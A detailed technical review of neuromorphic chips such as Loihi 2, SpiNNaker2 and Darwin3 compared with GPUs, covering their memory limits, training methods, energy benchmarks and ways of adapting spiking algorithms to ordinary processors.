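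IBM's NorthPole keeps memory beside the arithmetic units but doesn't use spikes. Its cores do dense, low-precision matrix multiplication for ordinary networks, and the weights and intermediate results stay on the chip while it runs. It multiplies even when values are zero, so it wouldn't save work on a network with few active neurons. It also has no support for learning, because IBM built it only to run trained networks. Scholze and colleagues list it at 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 74 watts. Any advantage NorthPole has over a GPU comes from where it keeps its data and how it does dense arithmetic, not from sparse events, so it is useful for separating these two explanations of a neuromorphic chip's efficiency.

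### Specifications and the largest machines

The table gives the makers' figures for the three digital spiking chips, except for Loihi 2's range of weights, which comes from Ma and colleagues. Loihi 2's memory is the total for its 128 neuron cores. Its power is Hala Point's maximum divided by the number of chips, so it includes a share of the other electronics.

| | Loihi 2 | SpiNNaker2 | Darwin3 |
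|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Intel 4 (7 nm class) | GlobalFoundries 22 nm | GlobalFoundries 22 nm |
| Die area | 31 mm² | 102 mm² | 359 mm² |
| Transistors | 2.3 billion | 266 million gate equivalents | — |
| Maximum neurons | 1 million | about 150,000 | 2.35 million |
| Maximum synapses | 120 million | depends on software | over 100 million |
| On-chip memory | about 25 MB | 19.8 MB | — |
| Weights | 1 to 9 bits | 8 bits in current spiking software | 1 to 16 bits |
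| Power | about 2.3 W | 0.24 to 2.2 W | 1.8 W in a maze-solving test |

A gate equivalent is the area of one simple logic gate, which usually has four transistors, so SpiNNaker2's figure corresponds to about a billion transistors.

A Loihi 2 core can use at most 128 KB for synapses, so a full chip has about 134 million bits for them. At Intel's maximum of 120 million synapses, that is just over one bit each. If each synapse had its own 8-bit weight, the chip could hold at most about 17 million, and fewer once it also stored which neurons they connect. With 1,000 such synapses per neuron, the limit would be about 17,000 neurons rather than a million.

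Chips like these can be combined into much larger machines. Hala Point, which Intel installed at Sandia National Laboratories in April 2024, has 1,152 chips in a box the size of a microwave oven. Intel says it supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2,600 watts.

Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey, also called Wukong, has 960 Darwin3 chips. The university says it has 15 servers with 64 chips each and uses about 2,000 watts in typical operation. insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025) gives its capacity as more than 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses.

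The largest SpiNNaker2 machine is at TU Dresden. Scholze and colleagues report that it has 35,000 chips and 5 million cores in eight racks. At 150,000 neurons per chip, it could in principle simulate about 5 billion neurons. The full design allows for 65,000 chips and more than 10 million cores, according to *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* (2024).

Intel compares Hala Point's neuron count with that of an owl's brain, and Zhejiang University compares Darwin Monkey's with a macaque's, but these comparisons are weak evidence of ability. At full capacity, Hala Point has about 110 synapses per neuron and Darwin Monkey about 50, while a neuron in the cortex has thousands. The machines' neurons are also much simpler than biological ones, and nobody knows how to connect them to do what an owl or a macaque does. Nor does the neuron count support the Zhejiang team's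 statement that its machine combines "advanced thinking abilities" with vision, hearing, language and learning, which is a claim about the software.

### What the design costs

**Memory.** SRAM takes up so much silicon that each chip can hold very little. Hala Point's neuron cores have about 27 GB of memory in total, a third of the HBM on a single H100. As Intel acknowledges, the only way to run a larger network on Loihi is to add chips, so commercial use depends on fitting much more into each one.

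The amount a programmer can use is smaller still. *Language Modeling on a SpiNNaker 2 Neuromorphic Chip* (2023) reports that the program usually occupies one of the four memory banks in each core. Nourse and Quinn (2026), in *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware*, put the usable space at about 92 KB per core, with 148 cores available to the user, which comes to about 13.6 MB per chip. The earlier example network of 10,000 neurons with 1,000 connections each takes 50 MB in the format a GPU uses, so it would need four SpiNNaker2 chips unless a programmer found a more compact format.

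Compression helps less with learning networks, because the chip needs to store a separate weight for each connection that learns separately. Ma and colleagues report that Darwin3's storage scheme reduces the memory for weights by a factor of 7 to 200 compared with chips without such a scheme, but they measured this on networks in which many connections share the same weight. Loihi 2 has a similar feature, and it can also generate connections from a random seed instead of storing them.

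**Precision.** Designers save memory by storing weights in a few bits. This does little harm to many trained networks, and recent GPUs also run networks with 4-bit numbers. Low precision is a bigger problem for learning, which often works through many tiny changes. In the earlier example, a third factor of 0.1 would change the weight by only 0.3, and a chip that rounds to the nearest whole number would never record it. SpiNNaker2 has hardware for stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random. It would add 1 to the weight about 30% of the time, so the average change would be right, but individual changes would be noisier.

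**Traffic between chips.** Links between chips carry much less data per second than the connections inside them. In Hala Point, the cores can exchange a total of 3.5 petabytes per second, but the links between chips can carry only 5 terabytes per second, 700 times less. Intel found that congestion between chips limited large applications on the first Loihi. Loihi 2 reduces this congestion by sending a spike to another chip once and copying it to the right cores there.

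How much this matters depends on the network. Hala Point's total chip-to-chip bandwidth averages about 4.3 gigabytes per second per chip. If a chip's million neurons each fire once per second, each spike goes to 100 other chips and each message takes 8 bytes, the chip has to send 0.8 gigabytes per second. The links could carry that in real time, ignoring messages that pass through a chip on their way elsewhere. At 20 times real time, the chip would have to send 16 gigabytes per second, which exceeds the links' capacity. A machine like this therefore works best on networks with mostly local connections. The brain has many local connections, but also many that reach farther.

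A sleeping core still uses power. Scholze and colleagues measured 235 milliwatts for a SpiNNaker2 chip with all its cores asleep at the lower voltage, compared with 425 milliwatts when every core was running a standard test program, so sleep saved less than half of the chip's power. Switching the cores off completely cut the chip's power to 75 milliwatts, but a core that is off can't respond to a spike. With every core asleep, the 35,000 chips in Dresden would draw a constant load of about 8 kilowatts, most of it from the sleeping cores. Sparse activity can't reduce power below this level, so a very quiet network uses most of its energy while idle.

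**Programming.** Intel says neuromorphic chips lack shared programming tools because the chips are fundamentally incompatible with standard programming models. Its open-source framework, Lava, is meant to give research groups a common base. Programmers can use it to test their networks on ordinary processors before moving them to a chip.

Programmers may still need to plan by hand how neurons are laid out across a chip's cores. The more connections each neuron has, the fewer neurons fit on a SpiNNaker2 core. Nourse and Quinn wanted a group of neurons in which each one inhibits all the others, so they worked out a formula for spreading the group over as many cores as possible. They also had to write their own neuron model, because the existing software had no synapse that multiplied two inputs.

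### Training

Loihi 2, SpiNNaker2, Darwin3 and BrainScaleS-2 can all learn on the chip, but no standard method exists for training a large network on any of them. Backpropagation requires calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the output. This is difficult with spiking neurons because a small change usually has no effect until it pushes a neuron over its threshold. Researchers get around this by treating the threshold as a smooth curve during training, a method called surrogate gradients. They normally train on conventional hardware, then copy the weights to the neuromorphic chip.

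In *Hardware-Aware Fine-Tuning of Spiking Q-Networks on the SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic Platform*, Arfa, Vogginger and Mayr (2025) describe what the copying involves. They trained two small networks by trial and error in simulation, one to balance a pole on a moving cart and the other to swing up a jointed pendulum. They then converted the weights to 8-bit whole numbers. Most of the weights were so close to zero that they would have been rounded to zero, so the team first multiplied all the weights by a constant, although this cut off the largest ones. They found by experiment that a factor of 3 worked for the pole and 32 for the pendulum. The conversion also upset the balance between the weights and the firing thresholds. No formula could restore it, so they had to try a range of thresholds on the chip, one layer at a time.

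The converted networks performed as well as the originals, but none of the learning took place on the chip. The larger of the two networks also had only two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and searching for thresholds layer by layer would take much longer in a deep network.

Ma and colleagues trained a small network on the Darwin3 chip to recognise handwritten digits, using a spike-timing rule with rewards, and it got 96.0% right. A network trained elsewhere and converted to run on the same chip got 99.1%. The second network also had a better design for recognising images, so the learning rule may not explain the whole difference. The test is easy by current standards, so success on it is weak evidence that a local rule could train a large network.

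SpiNNaker2's packets can carry error signals as well as spikes. *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* reports using this to run a version of backpropagation on the chip itself. Scholze and colleagues consider that hard or even impossible on chips with fixed neuron circuits. The method is less like the brain than a local rule, but it lets the same machine train and run the network.

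### Where the programmes stand

SpiNNaker2 is in active use. The Dresden company SpiNNcloud Systems supplies single-chip boards, and Nourse and Quinn used one for work they published in July 2026. That same month, Scholze and colleagues wrote that the software for running large networks across the large Dresden machine was still under development, so the machine's 5 billion neurons remain a theoretical capacity. At Manchester, Oliver Rhodes told Scallan in October 2026 that part of his group's research still involves designing algorithms that fit within the hardware's limits.

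Intel described Hala Point in 2024 as a research prototype, the first of a family of large systems that it planned to share with its partners. It has offered Loihi 2 to members of its research community through a cloud service and on loan. It expected commercial products to follow "over the coming years."

Ma and colleagues first tested Darwin3 in December 2022, and Zhejiang University unveiled Darwin Monkey in August 2025 with several applications already running on it. BrainScaleS-2 is a university research system. IBM published its main results for NorthPole in 2023 and 2024. NorthPole is meant to run trained networks efficiently, so it competes more directly with GPUs than any of the spiking designs do.

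## Which hardware wins when both run the same task?

On small spiking networks that handle one input at a time, neuromorphic chips have used from 24 to tens of thousands of times less energy than GPUs. The largest gaps are due in large part to slow GPU software and would shrink with better code. The results for language models and for learning either favour neuromorphic chips much less or come from simulation.

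To judge a comparison, a reader needs to know the task, the network size, the GPU model, how many inputs the GPU handled at once, and which parts of the machine the energy figure covers. Many papers leave out at least one of these.

### Cortical simulation

Neuroscientists have long compared machines by running the same simulation on them, a model of cortex with 300 million connections. *Constructive community race* describes how several kinds of machine reached real-time speed on this model within a few years and then exceeded it, while the energy they needed fell considerably. Software improved along with the hardware, so a ranking from one year may not hold in the next.

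The two kinds of hardware need very different amounts of silicon to hold the model. At five bytes per connection, the model takes up 1.5 gigabytes, about 2% of an H100's memory. It would fill about 110 SpiNNaker2 chips, which each have about 13.6 megabytes of usable memory. If the neurons fire three times a second on average, those chips would process 900 million synaptic operations per second, or about 55,000 per core. Scholze and colleagues measured up to 12 million per second per core, so the cores would spend well under 1% of their time delivering spikes.

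Scaling up the power that Scholze and colleagues measured for a single chip gives about 26 watts for 110 chips with every core asleep and 47 watts with every core busy. A GPU drawing 300 watts would have to run the model 6 to 12 times faster than real time to use as little energy per simulated second. These estimates are calculated from component figures and leave out the circuit boards, the links between chips and the host computer.

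The model in the benchmark has fixed connections and no task to perform. The benchmark tests how well a machine delivers spikes, which any spiking learner would also need, but it doesn't measure the resources needed for learning.

### Control and sensing

Arfa and colleagues ran their two control networks on SpiNNaker2 and on a GTX 1650, an entry-level NVIDIA gaming card from 2019. The pole-balancing network has two hidden layers of 64 neurons and about 4,700 weights, and the larger pendulum network has about 69,000.

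| | Pole, SpiNNaker2 | Pole, GTX 1650 | Pendulum, SpiNNaker2 | Pendulum, GTX 1650 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.335 W | 7.39 W | 0.333 W | 7.29 W |
| Time | 20 ms | 19.7 ms | 30 ms | 44 ms |
| Energy | 6 mJ | 145 mJ | 10 mJ | 321 mJ |

The chip used 24 times less energy than the GPU on pole balancing and 32 times less on the pendulum task, with no loss of performance. The energy figures more likely cover a single decision than the whole episode that Arfa and colleagues report, because a full episode of pole balancing has 200 decisions and would take at least two seconds at the pace they set. They do not state the GPU's batch size or whether the figures include the host computer's energy.

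The times are similar partly because the team ran the chip in real time, at one step per millisecond. Each decision took 10 steps for the pole and 20 for the pendulum, so this setting accounts for half of the chip's time for the pole and two thirds for the pendulum.

Nourse and Quinn found a far larger gap. Their network passes activity around a ring of neurons, with only one active at a time. A robot could use it to produce a rhythm such as walking. They tested rings of 4 to 512 neurons. Three other groups, each the same size as the ring, control speed, direction and output, so the whole network had 16 to 2,048 neurons. Each run lasted 150 steps.

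The SpiNNaker2 chip was at least 200 times faster than the GPU, an RTX 4070 gaming card from 2023, and used roughly 20,000 to 60,000 times less energy. SpiNNaker2 took 5 to 12 microseconds per step and used 0.3 to 0.8 millijoules for the run, while the GPU took 2.4 milliseconds per step and used 15 to 18 joules. An Intel i5-3570K, a desktop processor from 2012, took 1.1 to 2.4 milliseconds per step and used 2.1 to 2.6 joules.

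Most of that gap seems to come from software. The GPU's time per step hardly changed as the network grew 128-fold, so it must have spent nearly all of each step on fixed delays. Arfa and colleagues' GPU times work out to 2.0 to 2.2 milliseconds per step, on a much weaker card with different networks. Both teams built their networks in PyTorch or a library based on it, which typically sends the GPU many small jobs at every step.

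A program written for speed might cut the fixed delays to the 5 microseconds assumed earlier. The RTX 4070 drew about 45 watts during these runs, so 150 such steps would use about 34 millijoules. SpiNNaker2 would still use about 40 to 110 times less energy but would no longer be faster, so its energy advantage looks much safer than its speed advantage. Nourse and Quinn acknowledge that they did not fully optimise the CPU and GPU versions, but they expect the chip to keep an advantage in both speed and energy.

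Their energy figure for the chip is an approximation. They measured the energy of the whole session, including loading and unloading, and assigned the run a share proportional to its duration. This estimate would be too low if the chip drew more power while running than while loading. But it implies a power draw of about 0.4 watts, close to what Scholze and colleagues measured with every core busy, so the error is probably small.

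Loading and unloading the network on SpiNNaker2 used more energy than running it. A PC had to work out where each neuron would go, open a connection to the chip, load the network and read back the results. These steps used 10 to 100 times more energy than the equivalent steps did with the CPU or GPU.

This overhead would matter little for a robot that loaded its network once and ran it for hours. But the software that Nourse and Quinn used could not yet feed new inputs to this kind of neuron during a run. They had to store every input spike on the chip beforehand, which left room for a ring of 524 neurons in a run of 150 steps but only 35 neurons in a run of 5,000. Runs long enough to justify the loading overhead are therefore still a projection for this network.

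Claims about sensing vary even more. In *A Scalable, Causal, and Energy Efficient Framework for Neural Decoding*, Mentzelopoulos, Asmanis and colleagues (2025) present a spiking network that predicts a monkey's cursor movements from electrodes in its brain. They tested it on 43 hours of recordings from six animals. When trained on single sessions, it predicted better than other networks that use only past and present signals, and they report that it used between 2.26 and 418.81 times less energy. The top of that range is 185 times the bottom, so the saving depends heavily on which network is used for comparison. The figures also compare networks, not chips, so they don't measure how much energy a change of chip would save.

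### Language models

Liu (2026), in *SymbolicLight V1*, trained a 194-million-weight language model that sends spikes into some layers and ordinary numbers into the rest. For comparison, Liu trained a 201-million-weight version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI design, on the same data. Both models then generated 200 tokens at a time on an RTX 2080 Ti, a 2018 gaming GPU, and on an AMD desktop processor.

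| | SymbolicLight | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU speed | 22.8 tokens per second | 91.5 tokens per second |
| GPU energy | about 2,848 mJ per token | about 905 mJ per token |
| CPU speed | 19.8 tokens per second | 24.6 tokens per second |
| CPU energy | 4,559 mJ per token | 3,752 mJ per token |

The spiking model was four times slower on the GPU and used about three times as much energy. The GPU energy figures are rough because Liu read its power once after each run instead of throughout. About 90% of the values Liu sampled from the model's spiking input stage were zero, but the program multiplied by the zeros anyway, so this sparsity saved no computation.

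Liu attributes the slow speed to the spiking neurons, which have to update one step at a time and don't fit the GPU's dense routines. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 also writes one token at a time. Neither program came close to the GPU's limit. Even with four bytes per weight, the GPU could read all of GPT-2's weights in about 1.3 milliseconds, but each token took 10.9 milliseconds. The fourfold difference may therefore come more from how many small jobs each program sent to the GPU than from spikes.

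The spiking model was also slightly worse at predicting text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, averaged 8.90, compared with 8.27 for GPT-2. A smaller GPT-2 with 123 million weights scored about the same as the spiking model, at 8.96. A comparison at equal quality would therefore use this smaller GPT-2, which is about two thirds the size of the spiking model and would presumably use less energy than the larger GPT-2. Liu could not confirm that the test texts were absent from the training data, so this match is tentative.

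These results concern a spiking model on a GPU, and Liu declines to estimate how it would perform on a neuromorphic chip. Such an estimate would need a record of every operation, the precision of the numbers and where each machine stores them, as well as a check on real hardware. At 8 bits per weight, the model would also fill about 12 Loihi 2 chips or 15 SpiNNaker2 chips, and sending data between them would use additional energy.

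Larger spiking language models exist, but their energy figures are estimates. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (Zhao, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) describes spiking versions of GPT-2 with up to 1.5 billion weights. Each neuron fires at most once in a fixed window, and the timing of the spike encodes the value. The largest model nearly matched ordinary GPT-2 on tests of common sense, averaging 49.5% compared with 51.6%. It did much worse at predicting the last word of a passage, scoring 39.4% compared with 51.2%. The team trained it on H100s and didn't run it on a neuromorphic chip.

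*Language Modeling on a SpiNNaker 2 Neuromorphic Chip* describes a language model that ran on the chip, and reports lower energy use than on conventional hardware when processing one input at a time. The model was a recurrent network whose units send messages only when they have output to send, and it was much smaller than current language models.

### Learning

All the comparisons so far used networks with fixed weights. Learning is more relevant to a brain-like algorithm, but the evidence about it is weaker.

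*SpikON* (Chen and Yang, 2026) presents a design for an accelerator that trains spiking networks on one example at a time. Chen and Yang wrote a full circuit description but did not build the chip. They estimated its area and power on a 28-nanometre process with standard industry software, and its speed with a simulator. The design would cover 35 square millimetres and draw about 12 watts. They compared these estimates with measurements from two GPUs, the one in Apple's M4 and NVIDIA's A40, a data-centre card.

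The test was to train an image-recognition network with about 9.2 million weights on four standard datasets. On average, the simulated accelerator completed 7.2 times as many training steps per second as the M4 and 11.5 times as many per joule. It was 1.4 times as fast as the A40 and 42.7 times as energy-efficient. The A40 was almost three times faster on one dataset of hand gestures, recorded at a higher resolution, but the accelerator still did 14.4 times as much training per joule.

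Part of this advantage seems to come from a more efficient training method that Chen and Yang also devised, which made the M4 itself 1.7 times faster and 1.9 times more energy-efficient. The larger figures appear to compare the new method on the accelerator with the old method on the GPU. If so, with the same method on both, the accelerator would be about four times as fast as the M4 and six times as energy-efficient. The new method also cut the A40's training time by 32%, which would be enough to cancel the accelerator's average speed advantage over that card, though its energy advantage would remain large.

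A comparison with a second simulated design is more informative about the architecture. Chen and Yang replaced the part of their accelerator that handles spikes with a dense grid of arithmetic units, like those in Google's AI chips, and kept the number of units the same. Their own design was 26.8 times as fast and 15.8 times as efficient. Processing several time steps at once made it 3.8 times faster. Skipping zeros, and reusing results when the spikes changed little from one step to the next, cut the energy of the forward pass by 71%. The same team simulated both designs, so the comparison depends heavily on how well they optimised the dense one.

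The training method is only partly brain-like. It trains the network on one example at a time and doesn't carry errors back through earlier time steps, but it still sends them back through all the layers. Chen and Yang rejected spike-timing rules because such rules have low accuracy and scale poorly to large networks. Their design also uses 32-bit numbers and external HBM, so it lacks two features that help neuromorphic chips save energy.

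Training a spiking network on ordinary GPUs is also slow. Liu used four A800s, a version of the A100 that NVIDIA made for China. GPT-2, with 123 million weights, took 3.5 hours to train. The less demanding version of the spiking model took 16.1 hours on the same amount of text, which is 4.6 times as long, though it has only 1.6 times as many weights (194 million).

### How energy comparisons go wrong

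Many papers estimate the energy use of spiking networks by counting operations. Spiking networks appear to use far less energy by this measure because they rely on additions, which take much less energy than multiply-accumulates. Zhao and colleagues call this approach "imprudent" because it ignores the energy used to update the neurons. Their own estimate multiplies the number of spikes by a fixed energy per spike, and they warn that it omits weight storage, memory traffic and communication between cores. On digital chips, these can account for most of the energy use, and the energy they use doesn't fall in proportion to the number of spikes.

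Memory access can remove much of an addition's energy advantage over a multiply-accumulate (MAC). Suppose, in round numbers, that an addition takes 1 picojoule, a MAC takes 5, and each read or write to nearby memory takes 5. One group of researchers, in work on brain-computer interfaces, assumed three reads and one write per MAC, and two reads and one write per addition. With those counts, a MAC takes 25 picojoules in total and an addition takes 16, so the addition's advantage falls from fivefold to about 1.6-fold.

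A spiking network also has to add more than once if its neurons fire repeatedly. According to Zhao and colleagues, neurons in SpikingBERT, an earlier spiking language model, fire about 3.2 times each for every input. If only arithmetic is counted, SpikingBERT uses 3.2 picojoules per connection compared with 5 for the ordinary network, a saving of 36%. If memory accesses are included, it uses 51 picojoules compared with 25, or about twice as much energy. Including memory accesses also reduces the saving for SpikeLM, whose neurons fire about 1.2 times each, from fourfold to 1.3-fold. Ordinary chips also reuse numbers they have already fetched, which would make the comparison worse for the spiking networks.

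Measurements on real chips avoid this mistake, but they can still mislead if the neuromorphic chip is compared with a weak GPU. The GTX 1650 was already six years old when Arfa and colleagues published their comparison, and any GPU performs badly when it runs slow code on a network that uses only a tiny part of it. Older hardware can also put the neuromorphic chip at a disadvantage. SpiNNaker2 is made with a 22-nanometre process, which is much less advanced than the RTX 4070's, and it would probably use less energy if it were made with a newer one.

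Nearly all of these tests also use a batch size of one. This is fair for a robot, which has only one stream of inputs, and for a learner that must update its weights after every example, but it is misleading for a data centre that can serve many users together. Nourse and Quinn ran 45 copies of their network as one batch on a consumer GPU while searching for good settings. If the RTX 4070 took no longer for 45 copies than for one, its energy per copy would fall to about 0.4 joules or less. SpiNNaker2 would still use several hundred times less, but the gap would have narrowed 45-fold without any change to the GPU's code.

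Leaving out the host computer can exaggerate the power saving too. In the pole-balancing test, the chip drew about a third of a watt and the GPU drew 7.4 watts. If each needed a small 10-watt host, the totals would be 10.3 and 17.4 watts, and the 22-fold difference would shrink to 1.7-fold. Neuromorphic chips therefore reduce total power by the largest factor in devices where the rest of the electronics uses very little, such as sensors and implants.

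### NeuroBench and its critics

NeuroBench, a collaboration across much of the neuromorphic research community, is the main attempt to standardise these comparisons. Barba Roque and Cruz (2025), in *Energy Aware Development of Neuromorphic Implantables*, describe it as the first standard framework of its kind. It provides shared datasets for tasks such as vision and speech, and software that calculates a network's accuracy and the resources it would use. As a proxy for energy, the software counts how often neurons update their internal state and how many synaptic operations the network performs, with separate counts for multiply-accumulates (MACs) and additions.

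The operation counts are repeatable, and a developer can get them on a laptop without a neuromorphic chip. They also make it harder for a team to tailor a test to its own network. But the same count can mean very different energy use on different chips, and later researchers agreed that counting operations was not enough.

Two groups have tried to account for the missing memory use. One extended NeuroBench with the size of the network in memory and the number of memory accesses, using the counts of reads and writes in the example above. Because this group calculated accesses from the number of operations, its results can't show whether a chip or program moves data unusually well or badly. The other group wrote equations for the operations and memory accesses in each layer, then assigned each type an energy figure from earlier publications. This method accounts for differences between network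 designs, but its energy figures may not match the chip in question.

Barba Roque and Cruz searched 111 papers and found nine that proposed ways to assess the energy use of neuromorphic AI. They collected 13 measures from these papers and their colleagues' suggestions. The measures a developer can easily obtain tend to predict real energy use poorly, while the accurate ones require a chip or a detailed simulation of one. They consider operation counts useful mainly for tracking changes to a single design, because a rising count is a reasonable warning that energy use will rise too.

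### The pattern across the experiments

The table lists the comparisons that are detailed enough to set side by side. Only the first three rows report measurements of a neuromorphic chip against a GPU.

| Task | Network | Hardware | Batch size | Energy counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 4,700 weights | SpiNNaker2 and GTX 1650 | not stated | chip and GPU; host not stated | chip used 24 times less energy in about the same time | Arfa and colleagues |
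| Swinging up a pendulum | 69,000 weights | SpiNNaker2 and GTX 1650 | not stated | chip and GPU; host not stated | chip used 32 times less energy and took 32% less time | Arfa and colleagues |
| Producing a rhythm | 16 to 2,048 neurons | SpiNNaker2 and RTX 4070 | 1 | the run only, without loading | chip used at least 20,000 times less energy and was at least 200 times faster | Nourse and Quinn |
| Learning to recognise images | 9.2 million weights | simulated SpikON and real A40 | 1 | estimated for SpikON, measured for the GPU | SpikON 42.7 times as efficient and 1.4 times as fast | Chen and Yang |
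| Writing text | 194 million weights (spiking), 201 million (GPT-2) | both models on an RTX 2080 Ti | apparently 1 | GPU power, read once after each run | spiking model used 3.1 times more energy and was 4 times slower | Liu |

SpiNNaker2's advantage is largest on small networks, which leave most of the GPU idle while it still draws far more power than SpiNNaker2. A larger network would make better use of the GPU and need more neuromorphic chips, so the ratios for small networks are a poor basis for predicting those for large ones.

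Neuromorphic hardware's energy saving looks more robust than its speed advantage. In the rhythm test, the energy saving remains after a generous allowance for better GPU software, and SpikON appears to keep much of its efficiency advantage after a correction for its improved algorithm. The speed advantage disappears in both cases. An energy saving of ten to a hundred times is plausible on small tasks with a single stream of inputs, but claims of thousands of times depend on an inefficient GPU program.

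No experiment has tested a brain-scale learner. The largest ring that Nourse and Quinn timed has about 260,000 connections, while the human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, several hundred million times as many. None of the networks that ran on SpiNNaker2 was learning at the time. A brain-scale learner would need to store a vast number of changing weights and send spikes between many chips, and these small tests don't measure the resources either would take.

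## Can brain-like algorithms and ordinary processors be adapted to each other?

The comparisons above ran the same network on different chips, but designers can also change the network to suit the chip. If a GPU is slowed by spikes, scattered connections and steps that must run in order, a designer can replace each of them with something similar that a GPU handles well. Each replacement gives up part of what made the algorithm brain-like, and nobody knows which parts a human-level learner would need. Chip designers have also added small pieces of hardware to ordinary processors so that they handle sparse networks better.

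### Replacing spikes with numbers

If only the number of spikes in a short window matters, a program can compute that number directly instead of simulating each spike. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) does this in a large language model. It sets each layer's firing threshold to the average absolute value of the layer's values, divided by a constant.

Suppose a layer has the values 0.9, −0.3, 0.1 and 2.7. Their average absolute value is 1, and dividing it by a constant of 2 gives a threshold of 0.5. Dividing each value by the threshold and rounding gives spike counts of 2, −1, 0 and 5, where a negative count stands for inhibitory spikes. A GPU multiplies the weights by these whole numbers in the usual way. Software for a neuromorphic chip could turn the counts back into spikes. In binary, 5 is 101, so it needs two spikes over three steps if the chip gives the third step four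 times the weight of the first.

This method keeps some activity sparsity, because small values round to zero. It loses the timing of spikes within the window and the leak in the neuron's state. Each neuron also keeps no memory from one token to the next, and its threshold depends on the whole layer.

Some codes that rely on timing can also be converted to ordinary numbers. In the language models of Zhao and colleagues, a neuron encodes a value by how long before or after a reference time it fires. If *x* is the reference time minus the spike time, a layer of these neurons computes *y* = *Wx* + *b*, the same formula as an ordinary layer. The match is exact while the values stay within the time window, so a GPU can use one matrix multiplication instead of simulating spikes. Other parts of the model don't translate exactly, such as a step that needs the inverse of a square root, which the team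 approximated with a small fitted network. Neither translation would help with an algorithm that depends on the order in which spikes from different neurons arrive, as spike-timing learning rules do.

### Surrogate gradients

A designer who wants to keep the spikes can still train the network on a GPU with the surrogate gradients described earlier. The program runs the network forwards with its real thresholds. It uses the slope of a smooth curve only when it works backwards through the layers and time steps to find how each weight contributed to the error. Liu uses

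slope = 1 / (1 + (2*a*)²)

where *a* is the distance between the neuron's state and its threshold. The slope is 1 at the threshold, 0.5 at a distance of 0.5 and about 0.06 at a distance of 2, so neurons that nearly fired, or only just fired, receive most of the correction. Liu chose a curve that peaks at 1 because a steeper alternative, which peaks at 2.5, can magnify errors as they pass back through the layers.

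The finished network keeps its spikes, leak and reset, but the learning is no longer local, because errors travel through the whole network and back through earlier time steps. The GPU has to store every neuron's state at every step until the backward pass. For the earlier example of 10,000 neurons, that takes 40 kilobytes per step, or 40 megabytes per simulated second. The steps still have to run in order, and Liu chose a vocabulary with longer word pieces partly because fewer tokens mean fewer steps.

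### Parallel scans

Some recurrent networks can avoid running in order. Take a neuron that leaks but has no threshold:

v(t) = a × v(t−1) + x(t)

Each step is an instruction to multiply the state by *a* and add *x*, which can be written as (a, x). Two such instructions in a row are equivalent to a single instruction of the same form:

(a₁, x₁) followed by (a₂, x₂) = (a₁a₂, a₂x₁ + x₂)

Suppose *a* is 0.5, the state starts at zero, and the inputs are 4, 2, 6 and 8. Computed in order, the states are 4, 4, 8 and 12. A parallel scan gets the same result in two rounds:

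1. One group of threads combines steps 1 and 2 into (0.25, 4), while another combines steps 3 and 4 into (0.25, 11).
2. The GPU combines these two results into (0.0625, 12), which gives a final state of 12. In the same round, it combines the first pair with step 3 alone to get the missing state, 8.

Doubling the number of steps adds only one round, so 1,000 steps take about 10 rounds. With the 5-microsecond fixed delay assumed earlier, the total delay is about 50 microseconds instead of 5 milliseconds. The scan does more arithmetic, but a GPU running a small network has plenty of unused capacity.

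A threshold and reset break this method. Suppose the neuron fires when its state reaches 9 and then resets to zero. If it enters step 3 with a state of 4, it reaches 8 without firing, then reaches 12, fires and resets to 0. If it enters step 3 with a state of 6, it reaches 9, fires and resets, then ends at 8. Under the combined instruction (0.25, 11), the two final states would differ by only 0.5. No single multiplication and addition describes both cases. A correct summary needs a separate rule for each range of starting states, and the number of rules can grow with every step added.

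Liu's model contains both kinds of recurrence. Its input neurons have a threshold and reset, so the program computes their steps in order. Its later layers have a linear memory that loses half its content every 8 to 13 tokens. The program computes that memory for a whole text at once, using a convolution rather than a scan.

One remedy is to remove the reset and apply the threshold after the scan. The neuron in the example would still fire only at step 4. But if a fifth input of 8 arrived, it would reach 14 and fire again, whereas a neuron with a reset would reach 8 and stay silent. Without the reset, then, a spike no longer delays the next one. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) accept a loss of this kind in *SpikingBrain2.0*, which describes conventional spiking neurons as "poorly suited to large-scale training" and favours simpler ones without hard resets.

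Scans also need all the inputs in advance, which is fine for training on recorded text but not for a robot that receives its inputs one at a time. Scans work best when the neurons in a layer don't feed each other. Otherwise, *a* becomes a matrix, and combining two steps means multiplying two matrices. For 10,000 neurons, that takes a trillion multiply-accumulates, compared with 100 million for an ordinary step. Designers usually avoid this by having each unit store only its own past and mixing the results in later layers, which gives up most of the looped wiring found in the cortex.

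### Sparsity in blocks

A GPU can skip zeros efficiently if they fill whole tiles of the weight matrix, which scattered zeros rarely do. If a tile has 64 by 64 weights and each connection exists with a probability of one in a thousand, fewer than 2% of the tiles are empty. In the example network, where one connection in ten exists, practically none would be empty. If the designer packs the same number of connections into full tiles, the GPU can skip 90% of the tiles and process the rest at close to full speed. The network stays equally sparse, but each group of 64 neurons must now share the same blocks of 64 sources, so the designer can't set connections separately for each neuron.

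A mixture of experts does something similar for activity. It replaces a layer with several parallel copies, called experts, and a small router that picks one or a few for each token. In Pan and colleagues' larger model, each such layer has one expert that is always on and 16 others. The router picks one of the 16, so each token uses about 12 billion of the model's 76 billion weights.

An active expert uses all its weights. About 15% of the model's weights are in use at any moment, while in the cortex perhaps one neuron in a thousand fires in a given millisecond. The memory saving is also smaller than the saving in arithmetic, because the machine must store all the experts and different tokens need different ones. If 16 tokens chose at random, they would use about 64% of the experts, so even a small batch requires reading most of the weights. Load can also be uneven. Early in training, the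 team had to make extra local copies of the most popular experts to limit traffic between GPUs.

### Generating connections instead of storing them

Large simulations of brain tissue run out of memory because they have so many connections. In their conference abstract *Larger GPU-accelerated brain simulations with procedural connectivity*, Knight and Nowotny (2020) put the usual minimum storage at 32 bits per synapse. They avoid storing the connections by regenerating them whenever a neuron fires. The GPU uses the neuron's number to start a random number generator, which produces the same sequence each time. The sequence determines the neuron's targets and weights, which the GPU discards after delivering the spike.

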